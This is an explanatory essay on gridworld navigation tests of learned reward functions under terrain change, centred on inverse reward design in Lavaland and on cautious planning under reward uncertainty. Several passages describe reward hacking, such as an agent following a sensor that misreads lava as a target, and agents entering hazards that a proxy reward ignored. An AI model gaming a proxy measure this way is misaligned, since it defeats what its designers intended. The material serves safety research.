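# Simulated navigation tests of learned reward models when the terrain changes

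## What these tests measure and how they are set up

A robot that plans its own route needs a way to compare routes. In much of robotics and machine learning, a reward function does this by assigning a number to each place or movement. Few engineers can write down everything that matters, so researchers often have a program infer the reward function from what people write, label or demonstrate. These people have certain terrain in mind, and a function that fits their wishes there can fail badly elsewhere. Simulated navigation tests measure this kind of failure. A program learns a reward function in one small artificial world, the experimenter changes the world, and the score is how often the simulated robot ends up somewhere harmful.

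### A map of fifteen cells

A map of three rows and five columns is enough to show the main ideas.

| dirt | dirt | dirt | dirt | dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | dirt | grass | dirt | **target** |
| dirt | dirt | dirt | dirt | dirt |

The robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and has at most twenty moves. Researchers call such a map a gridworld. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) compare theirs to a chess board. The agent, the program that chooses the moves, occupies one cell and can affect only that cell or step to a neighbouring one. The researchers kept their grids to at most ten cells by ten so that a failure would have few possible explanations. They regard the grids as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that misbehaves on a grid is unlikely to do better in a more complicated environment. Success on a grid does not show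 that an algorithm will behave safely elsewhere. The format is still in use, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a rerun of the same suite with language models choosing the moves.

The mathematical description of such a world is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, write it as a list of five things, M = ⟨S, A, T, r, H⟩:

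- S is the set of states, here the fifteen cells.
- A is the set of actions, here the four moves.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. On this map every move succeeds. On slippery ground a move to the right might instead send the robot down one time in ten.
- r is the reward function.
- H is the horizon, the limit of twenty moves.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there.

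Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, crossing the grass subtracts 3 more, and reaching the target adds 10. The straight route takes four moves and crosses the grass, for a total of −4 − 3 + 10 = 3. The route around the grass takes six moves, for a total of −6 + 10 = 4, so the robot should go around. A policy gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state and time step, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Some planners use the reward to choose among waypoints, which are intermediate target positions, instead of single steps. Such a planner might send the robot first to the cell above the grass and then to the target.

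### What the designer wants and what the robot gets

Suppose the designer would also want to penalize the robot 100 points for entering lava. The map has no lava, so she doesn't think of it, and the function she writes covers only moves, grass and the target. That function is the proxy reward. The true reward includes the lava penalty and describes what she wants. In an experiment, the experimenter knows the true reward but the agent does not.

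Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear reward functions, r(ξ; w) = w·φ(ξ), where ξ is a path, φ(ξ) is a list of counts along it, and w is a list of weights. For counts of moves, grass cells, lava cells and arrivals at the target, the true weights are (−1, −3, −100, 10) and the proxy weights are (−1, −3, 0, 10). Every path on the training map has a lava count of zero, so both functions give it the same score, and watching the robot on this map cannot reveal that the proxy omits the lava penalty.

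If lava replaces the grass, the straight route earns 6 under the proxy and the detour still earns 4, so a literal agent, one that maximises the proxy exactly as written, drives through the lava. The proxy's weight of zero makes lava as attractive as dirt and more attractive than grass, instead of marking it as unknown. Under the true reward, the straight route earns −94. The regret, which is the true reward of the best path minus that of the path taken, is 4 − (−94) = 98.

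A reward model is a function, learned from human input, that scores states or paths. It can also be a probability distribution over such functions. The distribution can include many possible weights for lava, and the planner must then handle the disagreement among them.

### Where learned rewards come from

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat nearly every kind of human input as a choice from a set of options. In the simplest case, the probability that a person picks option c is

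P(c | r) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options and β expresses how reliably the person picks the better one. If a person compares the two routes on the training map, worth 4 and 3 points, and β is 1, the formula gives the detour a probability of about 0.73. Bayes' rule then turns the person's actual choice into a posterior, the probabilities of the candidate reward functions after the evidence.

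The learner can infer different things from a choice depending on the options. If a person prefers the detour to the route across the grass, that is evidence that crossing the grass is worse than making two extra moves. It is not evidence about the target, because both routes end there. A demonstration, in which the person drives the route, counts as a choice among all possible routes, including those that never reach the target, so it is also evidence that the target is worth reaching. A written reward function is a choice too, because the designer picked it over others for the behaviour she expected from it. Labels are more direct. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, ask a user to mark each movement as good, unsafe or neutral, and attach a fixed reward to each category. Other methods learn from physical corrections or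 from when a person switches the robot off.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) found in *MAVRL* that demonstrations determine the reward along the demonstrated path but not across large parts of the map. Comparisons covered more of the map, but sometimes gave high reward to cells that the robot merely passed through often. Emergency stops identified bad regions but gave little information about where to go instead. On a grid named grid_trap, policies trained on a reward learned from a single demonstration scored 46.5, on a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is roughly the best possible. Adding comparisons, ratings and stops raised the score to 95.3. Part of that gain came from having more data. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback constant, one informative type often did better than a mixture on the grids.

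### The common protocol

Most of the experiments follow the same five steps.

1. The experimenter writes down a true reward and hides it from the agent.
2. A program learns a reward from human input on one or more training maps. Often the "human" is a second program that answers according to the true reward.
3. The experimenter changes the world.
4. The agent plans a path, or trains a new policy, on the test map, using the learned reward.
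5. The experimenter scores the result with the true reward.

Step 4 matters because a robot that had memorised the detour on the fifteen-cell map would go up, right four times and down, and would miss the lava by luck, even with no lava penalty in its reward. Baur and colleagues learn the reward once, freeze it, and train new policies in each altered world, which separates the quality of the reward from the learned behaviour of any one policy. Leike and colleagues omit step 2 because they found reward learning harder to express in gridworlds, so their map with moved lava tests how well a policy transfers when its reward was correct all along.

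The usual measure for step 5 is the hazard rate, the fraction of test runs in which the agent enters a hazard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose Lavaland experiment is the model for the map above, count runs that touch lava, and Reddy and colleagues report a crash rate. The hazard rate is easy to read but doesn't measure over-caution. A robot that spends all twenty moves bumping against the edge of the map has a hazard rate of zero, but its true reward is −20 and its regret is 24, so a score based on regret would reflect its over-caution. Leike and colleagues use a hidden performance function that also accounts for over-caution, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

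### What can change between training and test

Authors use "distribution shift" for almost any difference between training and test conditions. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort these differences by the part of the interaction that changes. They split one step into five factors,

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′),

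for the state, the observation the agent receives, its action, the next state and the reward. A shift is a change in the process behind at least one of them. For the first factor, that process is whatever sets up the world at the start of a run, including the layout of the map.

| Change | Factor | Example from Wibowo and colleagues | On the fifteen-cell map |
|---|---|---|---|
| New terrain | Initial state | Training on highways, then roundabouts and tunnels | Lava replaces grass |
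| Moved hazards | Initial state | Holes in different places at test time | Known lava moves up one row |
| New starting point | Initial state | Start on the right side of a grid instead of the bottom | Start in the lower right corner |
| Changed dynamics | Next state | Obstacles begin to move one cell per step | One move in ten slips sideways |
| Changed observations | Observation | The agent's view shifts by one cell along both axes | Lava appears one cell from its real place |

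The remaining two factors matter less here. One is a change in how the agent's hardware or software carries out its policy, such as coarser rounding of numbers. The other is a change in the reward itself, but experimenters normally keep the true reward fixed when they test learned rewards.

The taxonomy groups new terrain, moved hazards and new starting points under one factor. This makes sense for a policy, but it obscures differences that matter for a learned reward. If the reward already penalises lava correctly, the penalty stays correct when the lava moves, and the agent only has to plan again. If lava appears on a map that never had any, the reward model needs a value for lava that no human input supplied. A new starting point may add no new terrain but still lead the agent through cells that nobody labelled.

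Changes in appearance are hard to classify. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes a reward model, learned from human preferences, that kept a simulated car on the road and off the grass. The model failed when the colours of the road and grass changed together, probably because it had learned to link grey with road and green with grass. Wibowo and colleagues would classify a repainted scene as a change in the initial state, since the camera works as before, but for a reward model that depends on colour, the effect is much like that of a faulty camera.

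Wibowo and colleagues also separate a change between training and test from a change that arrives while the agent is still learning. In their own gridworld experiments, which are of the second type, they trained three standard learning algorithms for 400 episodes, changed one factor after episode 250, and rated each algorithm's performance and recovery from 0 to 1. When the obstacles began to move, the DQN algorithm scored 0.84 and PPO scored 0.39. PPO did better when the view shifted, scoring 0.73 to DQN's 0.53. Each figure averages only five runs, which varied widely. The agents also received the actual reward throughout, so the results do not describe learned reward models. They still give good reason to distrust claims of robustness that don't specify the kind of change.

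### Side effects, in two senses

The interest in forgotten terrain goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems about accidents in machine learning. Their example for one problem, "avoiding negative side effects", is a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but the robot could damage many other things in the room, and listing them all may not be feasible. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may, they write, "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. The zero weight on lava expresses this kind of indifference, since entering lava then carries no penalty.

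"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment in a toy environment with an easy goal, such as moving a block, and many obstacles, such as vases. The agent would have to learn to avoid the obstacles without being told to, and each episode would have a new random obstacle course so that the agent could not memorise one layout. The paper suggested that existing environments with lava flows might be suitable, and that real environments would be the next step after success in toy ones. One remedy it suggested was an agent that remains uncertain about its reward, with a prior that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good.

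Amodei and colleagues listed distributional shift as a separate problem, in which the objective is right but the training data are inadequate. Tests with new terrain involve both a flawed objective and distributional shift, because the proxy reward is incomplete from the start but the omission does no harm until the map changes.

The phrase "side effect" has since acquired two meanings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply it to a robot that drives into lava because its reward left lava out. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) also defines it broadly, as the unexpected and undesirable consequences of acting on an incomplete model. The other meaning is a needless change to the surroundings, especially one that is hard to undo. Leike and colleagues test for this with a box in the agent's way. The visible reward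 covers only the trip to the goal. The hidden performance function subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a continuous wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can no longer move it back.

Methods for preventing needless change usually measure the change itself. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarises two of them. Relative reachability penalises actions that reduce the agent's ability to reach other states, and attainable utility preservation penalises actions that alter how well the agent could pursue a set of unrelated goals. Neither method handles forgotten terrain in every case. If the middle cell of the small map is a lawn that the owner wants left alone, and the robot crosses it without leaving a mark, the true reward falls but there is no change in the surroundings for a penalty to measure. Navigation tests of learned rewards mostly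 count entries into such terrain, or into lava, so they measure side effects in the first sense.

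## Lavaland: terrain the designer forgot

A literal agent drives through lava because it treats the designer's weight of zero as a deliberate judgement that lava doesn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose interpreting her reward function in light of the map she had in mind when she wrote it. She judged the function by the behaviour it would produce on that map, so it is good evidence about whatever affected the robot's behaviour there and very poor evidence about anything else. They call the task of inferring the function she wanted from the one she wrote inverse reward design (IRD).

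In an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell told the lava story about a company whose designer pictures parks with dirt paths and some grass. The company then ships the robot to all fifty US states, including Hawaii, where there is lava. He also gave a more realistic example, in which a maker of household robots builds a warehouse of mock homes and hires roboticists to adjust the reward until the robot tidies them properly. Problems arise when the robot enters a house that contains something the warehouse lacked.

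### A reward function as evidence

The forward problem, reward design, has four parts: a true reward, a training map, a set of proxies the designer could write, and a model of how the robot behaves under each. The designer looks for the proxy that leads the robot to earn the most true reward. *RDA* (2026) automates reward design with a system that takes a text or video instruction and searches for a reward function that makes a learning algorithm produce the behaviour described. IRD reverses the problem, starting with a known proxy and an unknown true reward.

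This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from someone's behaviour. IRD instead infers the reward from a written function, and it needs the training map to connect that function to behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare IRD to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that others are not. The sentence doesn't strictly imply this, but a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Just as the listener considers what else the speaker could have said, IRD takes into account the other reward functions the designer could have written and how the robot would have behaved under each.

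### The designer model

The central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a proxy to the extent that it makes the robot behave well on the training map. As a formula,

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w\*·φ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ] ).

- w\* is the list of true weights, and w̃ is the list of proxy weights that the designer writes.
- M̃ is the training map, including the rules of movement but no reward.
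- ξ and φ(ξ) are a path and its list of counts, as before.
- π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is the probability that the robot takes path ξ on the training map when it follows the proxy. The paper makes this proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)), so the robot favours high-scoring paths without always taking the best one.
- E is the average over those paths.
- β is again the reliability of the person choosing, here the designer. At β = 0 she picks proxies at random and her choice carries no information. As β grows, she almost always picks a proxy that produces the best available behaviour.
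- The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get a probability, one still has to divide by the total over all the proxies she could have written.

The true weights are the same for every path, so the average simplifies to w\*·φ̃, where φ̃ lists the average counts the robot accumulates under the proxy.

Suppose that on the fifteen-cell map the designer can choose between only two proxies, one that sends the robot around the grass and one that sends it straight across, and β is 1. If the true grass weight is −3, she writes the detour proxy with a probability of about 0.73, the same as for a person comparing the two routes directly. If the true grass weight is 0, the detour is worth 4 points and the straight route 6, and the probability falls to about 0.12. Suppose a robot starts with even odds on the two grass weights and receives the detour proxy. By Bayes' rule, it should put a probability of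 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), about 0.86, on −3.

### The posterior and two ways to approximate it

With many candidate weights instead of two, the posterior is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w), where Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃(v)) dv.

P(w) is the prior probability of each candidate, before the robot sees the proxy. In the integral, v runs over every proxy the designer could have written, and φ̃(v) is the list of average counts that v would produce on the training map.

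Without the normalising constant Z̃(w), the inference would strongly favour a candidate that awarded an extra 1,000 points to every path over one that did not, although both rank the paths in the same order. Dividing by Z̃(w) cancels the bonus, because the bonus raises the candidate's score equally under every proxy.

The normalizer Z̃ also makes the posterior hard to compute. The set of possible proxies is usually infinite or very large, and finding the counts for even one of them means solving a planning problem. Z̃ is constant with respect to the proxy but changes with the candidate w, so a program can't drop it as it would an ordinary constant in Bayes' rule. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

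The first approximation replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of N proxies:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ).

Here φᵢ holds the counts the robot accumulates when it optimises the i-th sampled proxy, and φ_w holds the counts when it optimises the candidate w. The program needs to compute each φᵢ only once, but every new candidate requires another round of planning to find φ_w. In the conference proceedings, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print the first term as exp(w·φ_w), without β. This appears to be a misprint, and it makes no difference when β is 1. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), includes the β. It also suggests that adding the candidate to the sum helped in practice because the largest term in a sum of exponentials is often a fair approximation to the whole sum, and no achievable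 set of counts scores higher under w than φ_w.

The second approximation sums over paths instead of proxies:

Z(w) = ( ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ )^β.

This turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations. The program solves the training map with the proxy, records the average counts, and then infers the reward as if a person had given β demonstrations with those counts. A larger β represents more trust in the designer and so adds more imaginary demonstrations. In the grass example, where each proxy corresponds to one route, the designer model and this approximation give identical results when β is 1. At β = 2, they assign probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.97, respectively, to a grass weight of −3.

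### Why the lava weight keeps its prior

Split the candidate weights w into the lava weight, ℓ, and all the others, u. If the training map has no lava, every possible path on it has a lava count of zero, so

w·φ(ξ) = u·φᵤ(ξ) + ℓ·0 = u·φᵤ(ξ).

The numerator of the posterior becomes exp(β u·φ̃ᵤ), which does not contain ℓ. The normalising constant adds up terms of the same form, one for each proxy's behaviour on the same lava-free map, so it doesn't contain ℓ either. Call the whole ratio L(u). Then

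P(u, ℓ | w̃, M̃) ∝ L(u) · P(u) · P(ℓ | u),

and dividing by the posterior for u leaves

P(ℓ | u, w̃, M̃) = P(ℓ | u).

If the other weights are held fixed, the proxy doesn't change the probabilities for the lava weight. If the prior also treats lava as independent of the other terrains, the lava weight's posterior is the same as its prior. This also holds under both approximations, because all their counts come from the training map too. If the prior links the terrains, for example by making lava likely to resemble grass, evidence about grass will shift the belief about lava.

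The derivation also has a drawback, because the proxy affects the posterior only through the behaviour it produces on the training map. If a designer deliberately assigns −100 to lava but has only a lava-free map in mind, the robot learns no more about lava than if the designer had forgotten it.

### A short path through lava

An example test map has two paths to the target. The robot loses 1 point per step. The short path takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, and the long path takes 8 steps and crosses none. Both paths earn the same reward for reaching the target, so that reward doesn't affect the comparison. Before reading the proxy, the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10.

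| True lava weight | Short path | Long path | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 | Long |
| 0 | −4 | −8 | Short |
| +10 | 6 | −8 | Short |

A literal agent with a proxy weight of 0 for lava compares −4 with −8 and takes the short path. If the true weight is −10, its regret is 6 points. An IRD agent whose proxy came from a lava-free map still gives each row a probability of one third. It therefore doesn't treat the middle row as settled, although inference alone doesn't determine which path it should take.

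The result changes if the designer had this map in mind when she wrote the proxy. Suppose again that β is 1 and that she had two proxies to choose from, one for each path, and wrote the one that sends the robot the long way. If lava is worth −10 points, she would make that choice with a probability of about 0.998. If lava is harmless, the probability is about 0.018, and if lava is worth 10 points, it is below one in a million. The posterior puts about 98% on the −10 row even though the robot never touches lava on the training map, because it could have. This fits Hadfield-Menell's advice to Filan that a designer who notices something missing from the development environment should add it.

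### Four versions of Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld with the same terrain types, moves and kind of true reward as the fifteen-cell map. The four versions differ in what the robot can sense and in how the proxy uses that information.

In the simplest version, each terrain type has an indicator feature that is 1 on that terrain and 0 elsewhere. Lava has one too, but it is 0 in every training cell. The derivation above covers this case.

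The next version gives the robot two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target. The sensors always agree in training. On the test map, lava registers as target on one sensor and as grass on the other, and the proxy relies on the sensor that reports a target. This models reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a measurement that no longer tracks what the designer wanted. As with the missing lava, training doesn't determine all the weights. While the sensors agree, only the sum of their two weights for a terrain affects behaviour, so any division of that sum fits the training map equally well. Suppose a target is worth 10 points and grass −3. A lava cell is then worth 10 if all the weight is on the sensor that reads it as target, −3 if all the weight is on the other, and 3.5 if the weight is divided evenly.

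Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an indicator for unforeseen terrain is unrealistic, since a designer who forgot lava is unlikely to have built a lava detector. In the other two versions, the robot observes 50 numbers for each cell instead of indicators. The numbers are drawn from a multivariate normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on the terrain. In the raw-observation version, the experimenters took 1,000 labelled samples of dirt, grass and target and fitted a linear function from the 50 numbers to reward values of 0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass and 1 for the target. The samples included no lava, which has its own distribution, so the proxy assigns it an arbitrary value.

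IRD can still help without a lava indicator. If one of the 50 numbers measured heat and stayed near zero on dirt, grass and target, its weight would have almost no effect on training behaviour. The posterior would leave that weight uncertain, so the value of a hot lava cell would also be very uncertain. The experiment did not label any of the numbers as measuring heat, but the same reasoning applies to any combination of them that distinguishes lava and made no difference in training.

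The last version puts a classifier between the numbers and the reward. It labels every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigns the same three values to the labels. The classifier has no label for any other terrain, so it gives every lava cell one of these three labels.

### The settings and the results

The experimenters generated maps at random, with a preference for neighbouring cells of the same type. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, which is the training mixture with one cell in twenty turned to lava. Even with this little lava, an agent that ignores it will often touch it. If the lava cells were scattered independently, such an agent would hit at least one on a ten-cell path about 40% of the time. Clustering lowers that figure because the same amount of lava lies on fewer routes.

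The experiment compared the hazard rate of a literal agent with those of IRD agents using either of the two approximations. The IRD agents chose the path with the best worst case across weights sampled from the posterior. In the two versions with indicators, the experimenters drew the proxy uniformly at random, so the literal agent in those versions was not following a carefully designed function.

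Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the hazard rates in a bar chart and give no numbers in the text. They report that the IRD agents avoided the lava when it had its own indicator, and entered the deceptive cells less often than the literal agent when the sensors disagreed. The results were essentially the same with raw observations as with indicators. This is the most interesting of the four findings, because neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava.

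Every method found the version with classifier outputs hardest. The literal agent did worse because a single lava cell labelled as a target is enough to lead it astray. It searches the whole map for the highest value, so small errors accumulate. To illustrate with an invented map size and error rate, 5% lava on a map of 400 cells is 20 cells. If the classifier mislabelled each of them as a target one time in ten, independently, the chance of at least one false target would be about 88%.

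The IRD agents had a different difficulty. Their candidate rewards were linear functions of the 50 numbers, but the training behaviour they had to explain came from planning on the classifier's labels, which are not linear functions of those numbers. The agents had to find linear weights that reproduced the behaviour and also identify which weights the behaviour did not determine. With raw observations, the proxy reward is itself linear, so finding weights that reproduce the behaviour is considerably easier.

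There are reasons to read the chart cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't report how many runs each bar represents, and the published caption doesn't explain the error bars, though a conference reviewer asked what they meant. They chose their planner after comparing six variants on the same two indicator set-ups used in the main results, so those results may overstate how well the method works. The literal agent also lacks both the posterior and the worst-case planner, so the experiment supports the combination over literal optimisation but doesn't show how much each part contributes.

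### What the result depends on

The method can represent only rewards that are weighted sums of the available features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it would probably fail if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell. For example, ignoring dirt and movement penalties, suppose the target is pure yellow, grass is pure green and lava is pure red. Yellow light is red plus green, so a linear reward must make the target's value equal to the sum of the lava and grass values. If the target is worth 10 and grass is worth −3, lava has to be worth 13. The training map would therefore fix lava's value above the target's, even though the map contains no lava. The posterior would then be confident about lava's value when it should be uncertain.

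The evidence doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the lava weight, so any reason to avoid lava must come from the prior. If the candidate weights on the two-path map were −3, 0 and +3, the short path would be worth −7, −4 or −1. These are all better than the long path's −8, so the robot would cross the lava however it handled the uncertainty. It would do so even if the true weight were −10 and it had computed the posterior perfectly. A reviewer of the paper asked what should be done about the prior. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the paper used a normal distribution "because we're being lazy" and that a better prior would allow for rare, very bad outcomes. Choosing such a prior means deciding in advance how bad unknown terrain might be, which is part of what the designer failed to specify.

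No person wrote a reward function in the Lavaland experiment. The model assumes that a designer's mistakes are independent and that she makes serious ones less often. Real designers may instead share the same blind spots. The paper leaves systematic errors and studies with people to future work. Hadfield-Menell later reported one such study, in which thirty people recruited online worked with a Lavaland of five terrain types. Each participant saw the path the robot should take and moved sliders to set the reward weights. In one condition, they wrote a separate reward for each of five maps, and the program used the IRD model to combine them. In the other, they looked for a single reward that worked on all five maps. Separate rewards took less time and led to lower regret on 100 new maps. Participants also found them easier to use, giving them an average ease-of-use rating of 5.49, against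 2.35 for the single reward.

That is good evidence that the inference can use rewards written by people, but weaker evidence about how it handles terrain the designer forgot. The participants were reproducing a path someone showed them, so they had no preferences of their own that they could forget to include. The study also measured regret rather than entries into a hazard nobody had foreseen.

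The robot also has to know the training map, which represents the conditions the designer had in mind. In a simulation, the experimenter can supply this map, but elsewhere someone would have to record the test conditions or guess at them. Other recent work does not need this information. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the proxy as independent of the environment once the true reward is given, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against every proxy that is sufficiently correlated with the true reward. IRD uses the extra information to tell which of the written weights had any effect.

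The program must solve the training map exactly for every candidate reward, which takes little computation on a small grid but is the main obstacle to using the method in larger worlds. The designer model also assumes that the robot planned nearly optimally while the designer was choosing her reward function. If the planner is weak, a good designer may deliberately write something other than the true reward to compensate. For example, she may add points along the way for a robot that can look only a few steps ahead. A program that assumes a strong planner would mistake those points for part of the true reward.

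## After Lavaland: cautious planning and questions to the designer

An IRD agent with a posterior still has to choose a route. The simplest method is to score each path by its average reward across the candidate weights. On the map with two paths, where lava is worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, the short path through the lava averages −4 and the long path averages −8. The agent therefore drives through the lava, as a literal agent would.

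The same thing happens with any linear reward. The average of w·φ(ξ) over the posterior is w̄·φ(ξ), where w̄ is the list of average weights, so maximising the average reward means planning as if w̄ were certain. A lava weight that averages zero has the same effect as a zero the designer wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning this way ignores the uncertainty they had computed.

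Cautious planning takes the spread of the candidates into account. The worst case is −14 for the short path and −8 for the long one, so a robot that compares worst cases takes the detour. But if the unfamiliar cell was really worth +10, the short path would have earned 6 points, 14 more than the detour.

Another cautious rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. The lava weight has a standard deviation of about 8.2, so subtracting two standard deviations gives the short path a score of about −20, and the robot again goes around. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same switch with a posterior learned from a demonstration. The reward was known for every cell on a small grid except one, whose prior had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The single demonstration was equally consistent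 with crossing that cell and with avoiding it. From the bottom right corner, going through the unknown cell had an expected value of 8.0 and going around it 5.2, so a planner that used the mean went through. Subtracting two standard deviations lowered the value of going through to 2.7, and the planner went around.

### Worst case per path and per step

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered two ways to take the worst case over a set of weights w₁, …, w_N sampled from the posterior. One scores the whole path under each sample and keeps the lowest total:

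score(ξ) = minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

The other takes the lowest value separately at every step:

score(ξ) = Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ),

where sₜ is the cell the robot occupies at step t. The two rules agree on the two-path map, which has only one uncertain cell.

Taking the worst case over the whole path and taking it at each step can lead to different routes when a path crosses two unfamiliar terrains. Suppose each step scores −1, and a four-step shortcut crosses one cell of gravel and one of mud. The planner has two samples, one giving gravel +10 and mud −10 and the other giving the reverse. Over the whole path, the two weights cancel under either sample, so the worst case is −4 and the robot prefers the shortcut to an eight-step detour. Step by step, gravel and mud each count as −10, so the shortcut totals −24 and the robot takes the detour.

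The step-by-step rule has combined two values that never appear together in a single sample. That is too pessimistic if the terrains really do offset each other. This pattern can arise when two features always occur together in training, as with Lavaland's two sensors. But with few samples, the offset may be a coincidence, and the true reward may penalise both terrains.

In the appendix to their 2017 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two rules on the versions of Lavaland with terrain indicators. The choice of rule mattered more than anything else they varied, and the step-by-step rule was substantially more robust. They suspected that this came from approximating the posterior with samples. The step-by-step rule can use a different sample to capture the worst case for each terrain, while the rule applied over a path needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every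 terrain at once.

A rough calculation supports their explanation. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sample has a 0.2 probability of giving each terrain a strongly negative weight, independently of the other terrains and samples. With 20 samples, the chance that every terrain gets such a weight at least once is about 97%. The chance that at least one of the 20 samples penalises all three terrains together is about 15%.

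The step-by-step rule is also easier to compute because it gives each cell one fixed value, which an ordinary planner can use. The worst case over a path can't be split into values for single cells, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a linear programming method for it.

### The reference point

A planner that averages rewards over the candidate reward functions chooses the same path wherever the zero of the reward scale lies. Adding the same feature counts to every path changes all the averages by the same amount, so their order stays the same. It can change a worst-case planner's choice, because the added counts are worth different amounts under different candidates.

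On the two-path map, changing which reward counts as zero can send a worst-case planner into the lava. Each row below subtracts a different reference from both paths under each of the three lava weights, then takes the worst case.

| What counts as zero | Short path, worst case | Long path, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | −14 | −8 | Long |
| The long path | −6 | 0 | Long |
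| The short path | 0 | −14 | Short |
| A total over both paths | about −6 | about −14 | Short |

With the short path's score set to zero, the long path scores 6, −4 and −14 under the three weights. Its worst score is below zero, so the robot takes the short path through the lava. In general, the robot keeps to the reference path unless another path scores higher under every candidate weight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

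- The features of the starting cell. A robot that is very unsure about everything else then tries to stay where it is.
- The average feature counts from the training map. The robot then falls back on the kind of path it would have taken in training.
- For each candidate w, the logarithm of ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ, taken over all paths. This corrects for candidates that make a lot of reward available.

The last row of the table applies the logarithm to the two paths, which is close to comparing their regrets. At worst, the short path loses 6 points relative to the best path and the long path loses 14, so the planner takes the short path, through the lava. If the three candidate weights were −100, 0 and +10, the short path could lose 96 points and the long path 14, so the planner would go around.

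The average from the training map performed best. It contains no lava, so after it is subtracted, only paths that cross lava carry uncertainty about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also attribute its performance to the similarity between the maps, since a robot on the test map could usually still find a path like those in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. If a river of lava separated the robot from its target, no path across would resemble the training paths, and the fallback would give little guidance.

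### What caution costs

Lavaland could not show whether the planner was too cautious, because lava was the only unfamiliar terrain and the hazard rate was the only score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner would also avoid good things, "like a giant pot of gold".

On the two-path map, the cautious robot's regret is 0, 4 or 14 points under the three lava weights, an average of 6. The robot that plans on the mean has a regret of 6, 0 or 0, an average of 2. If the three weights are equally likely, caution triples the expected regret. Caution makes sense when the terrain might be worse than the candidate weights imply, or when gains on other days can't make up for a wrecked robot. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) measures the uncertainty of each feature's weight and adjusts the weight according to how much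 risk the operator accepts. The paper links lower risk to safety on the explicit condition that unseen terrain has a low or negative true reward.

Bajgar and colleagues measured how much caution reduced performance on 100 random 8-by-8 grids where new ground was not especially dangerous. Each cell's reward came from a normal distribution, and the program received five short demonstrations. Their cautious policies maximised the average reward over the worst tenth of the posterior, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Scores run from 0 for random movement to 100 for the best possible policy.

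| Inference method | True score, mean policy | True score, cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, a slow sampling method used as the reference | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL, the faster method that Bajgar and colleagues propose | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL, an earlier fast method | −22.2 | 36.7 |

With QVIRL, caution lowered the overall score by about 4 points and raised the score in the worst tenth of cases only from 49.0 to 49.7. These differences are small relative to the standard errors of 2 to 4 points, and the grids contained no rare disasters that caution could prevent. Caution helped much more with AVRIL, whose posterior was overconfident and fitted the data badly. With caution, its policy went from worse than random movement to mediocre. The truly optimal policy scored −4.1 in the worst tenth of cases under the reference posterior, because it crosses many cells about which the demonstrations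 gave no information. A planner that relies on the worst-tenth score would therefore reject the optimal policy.

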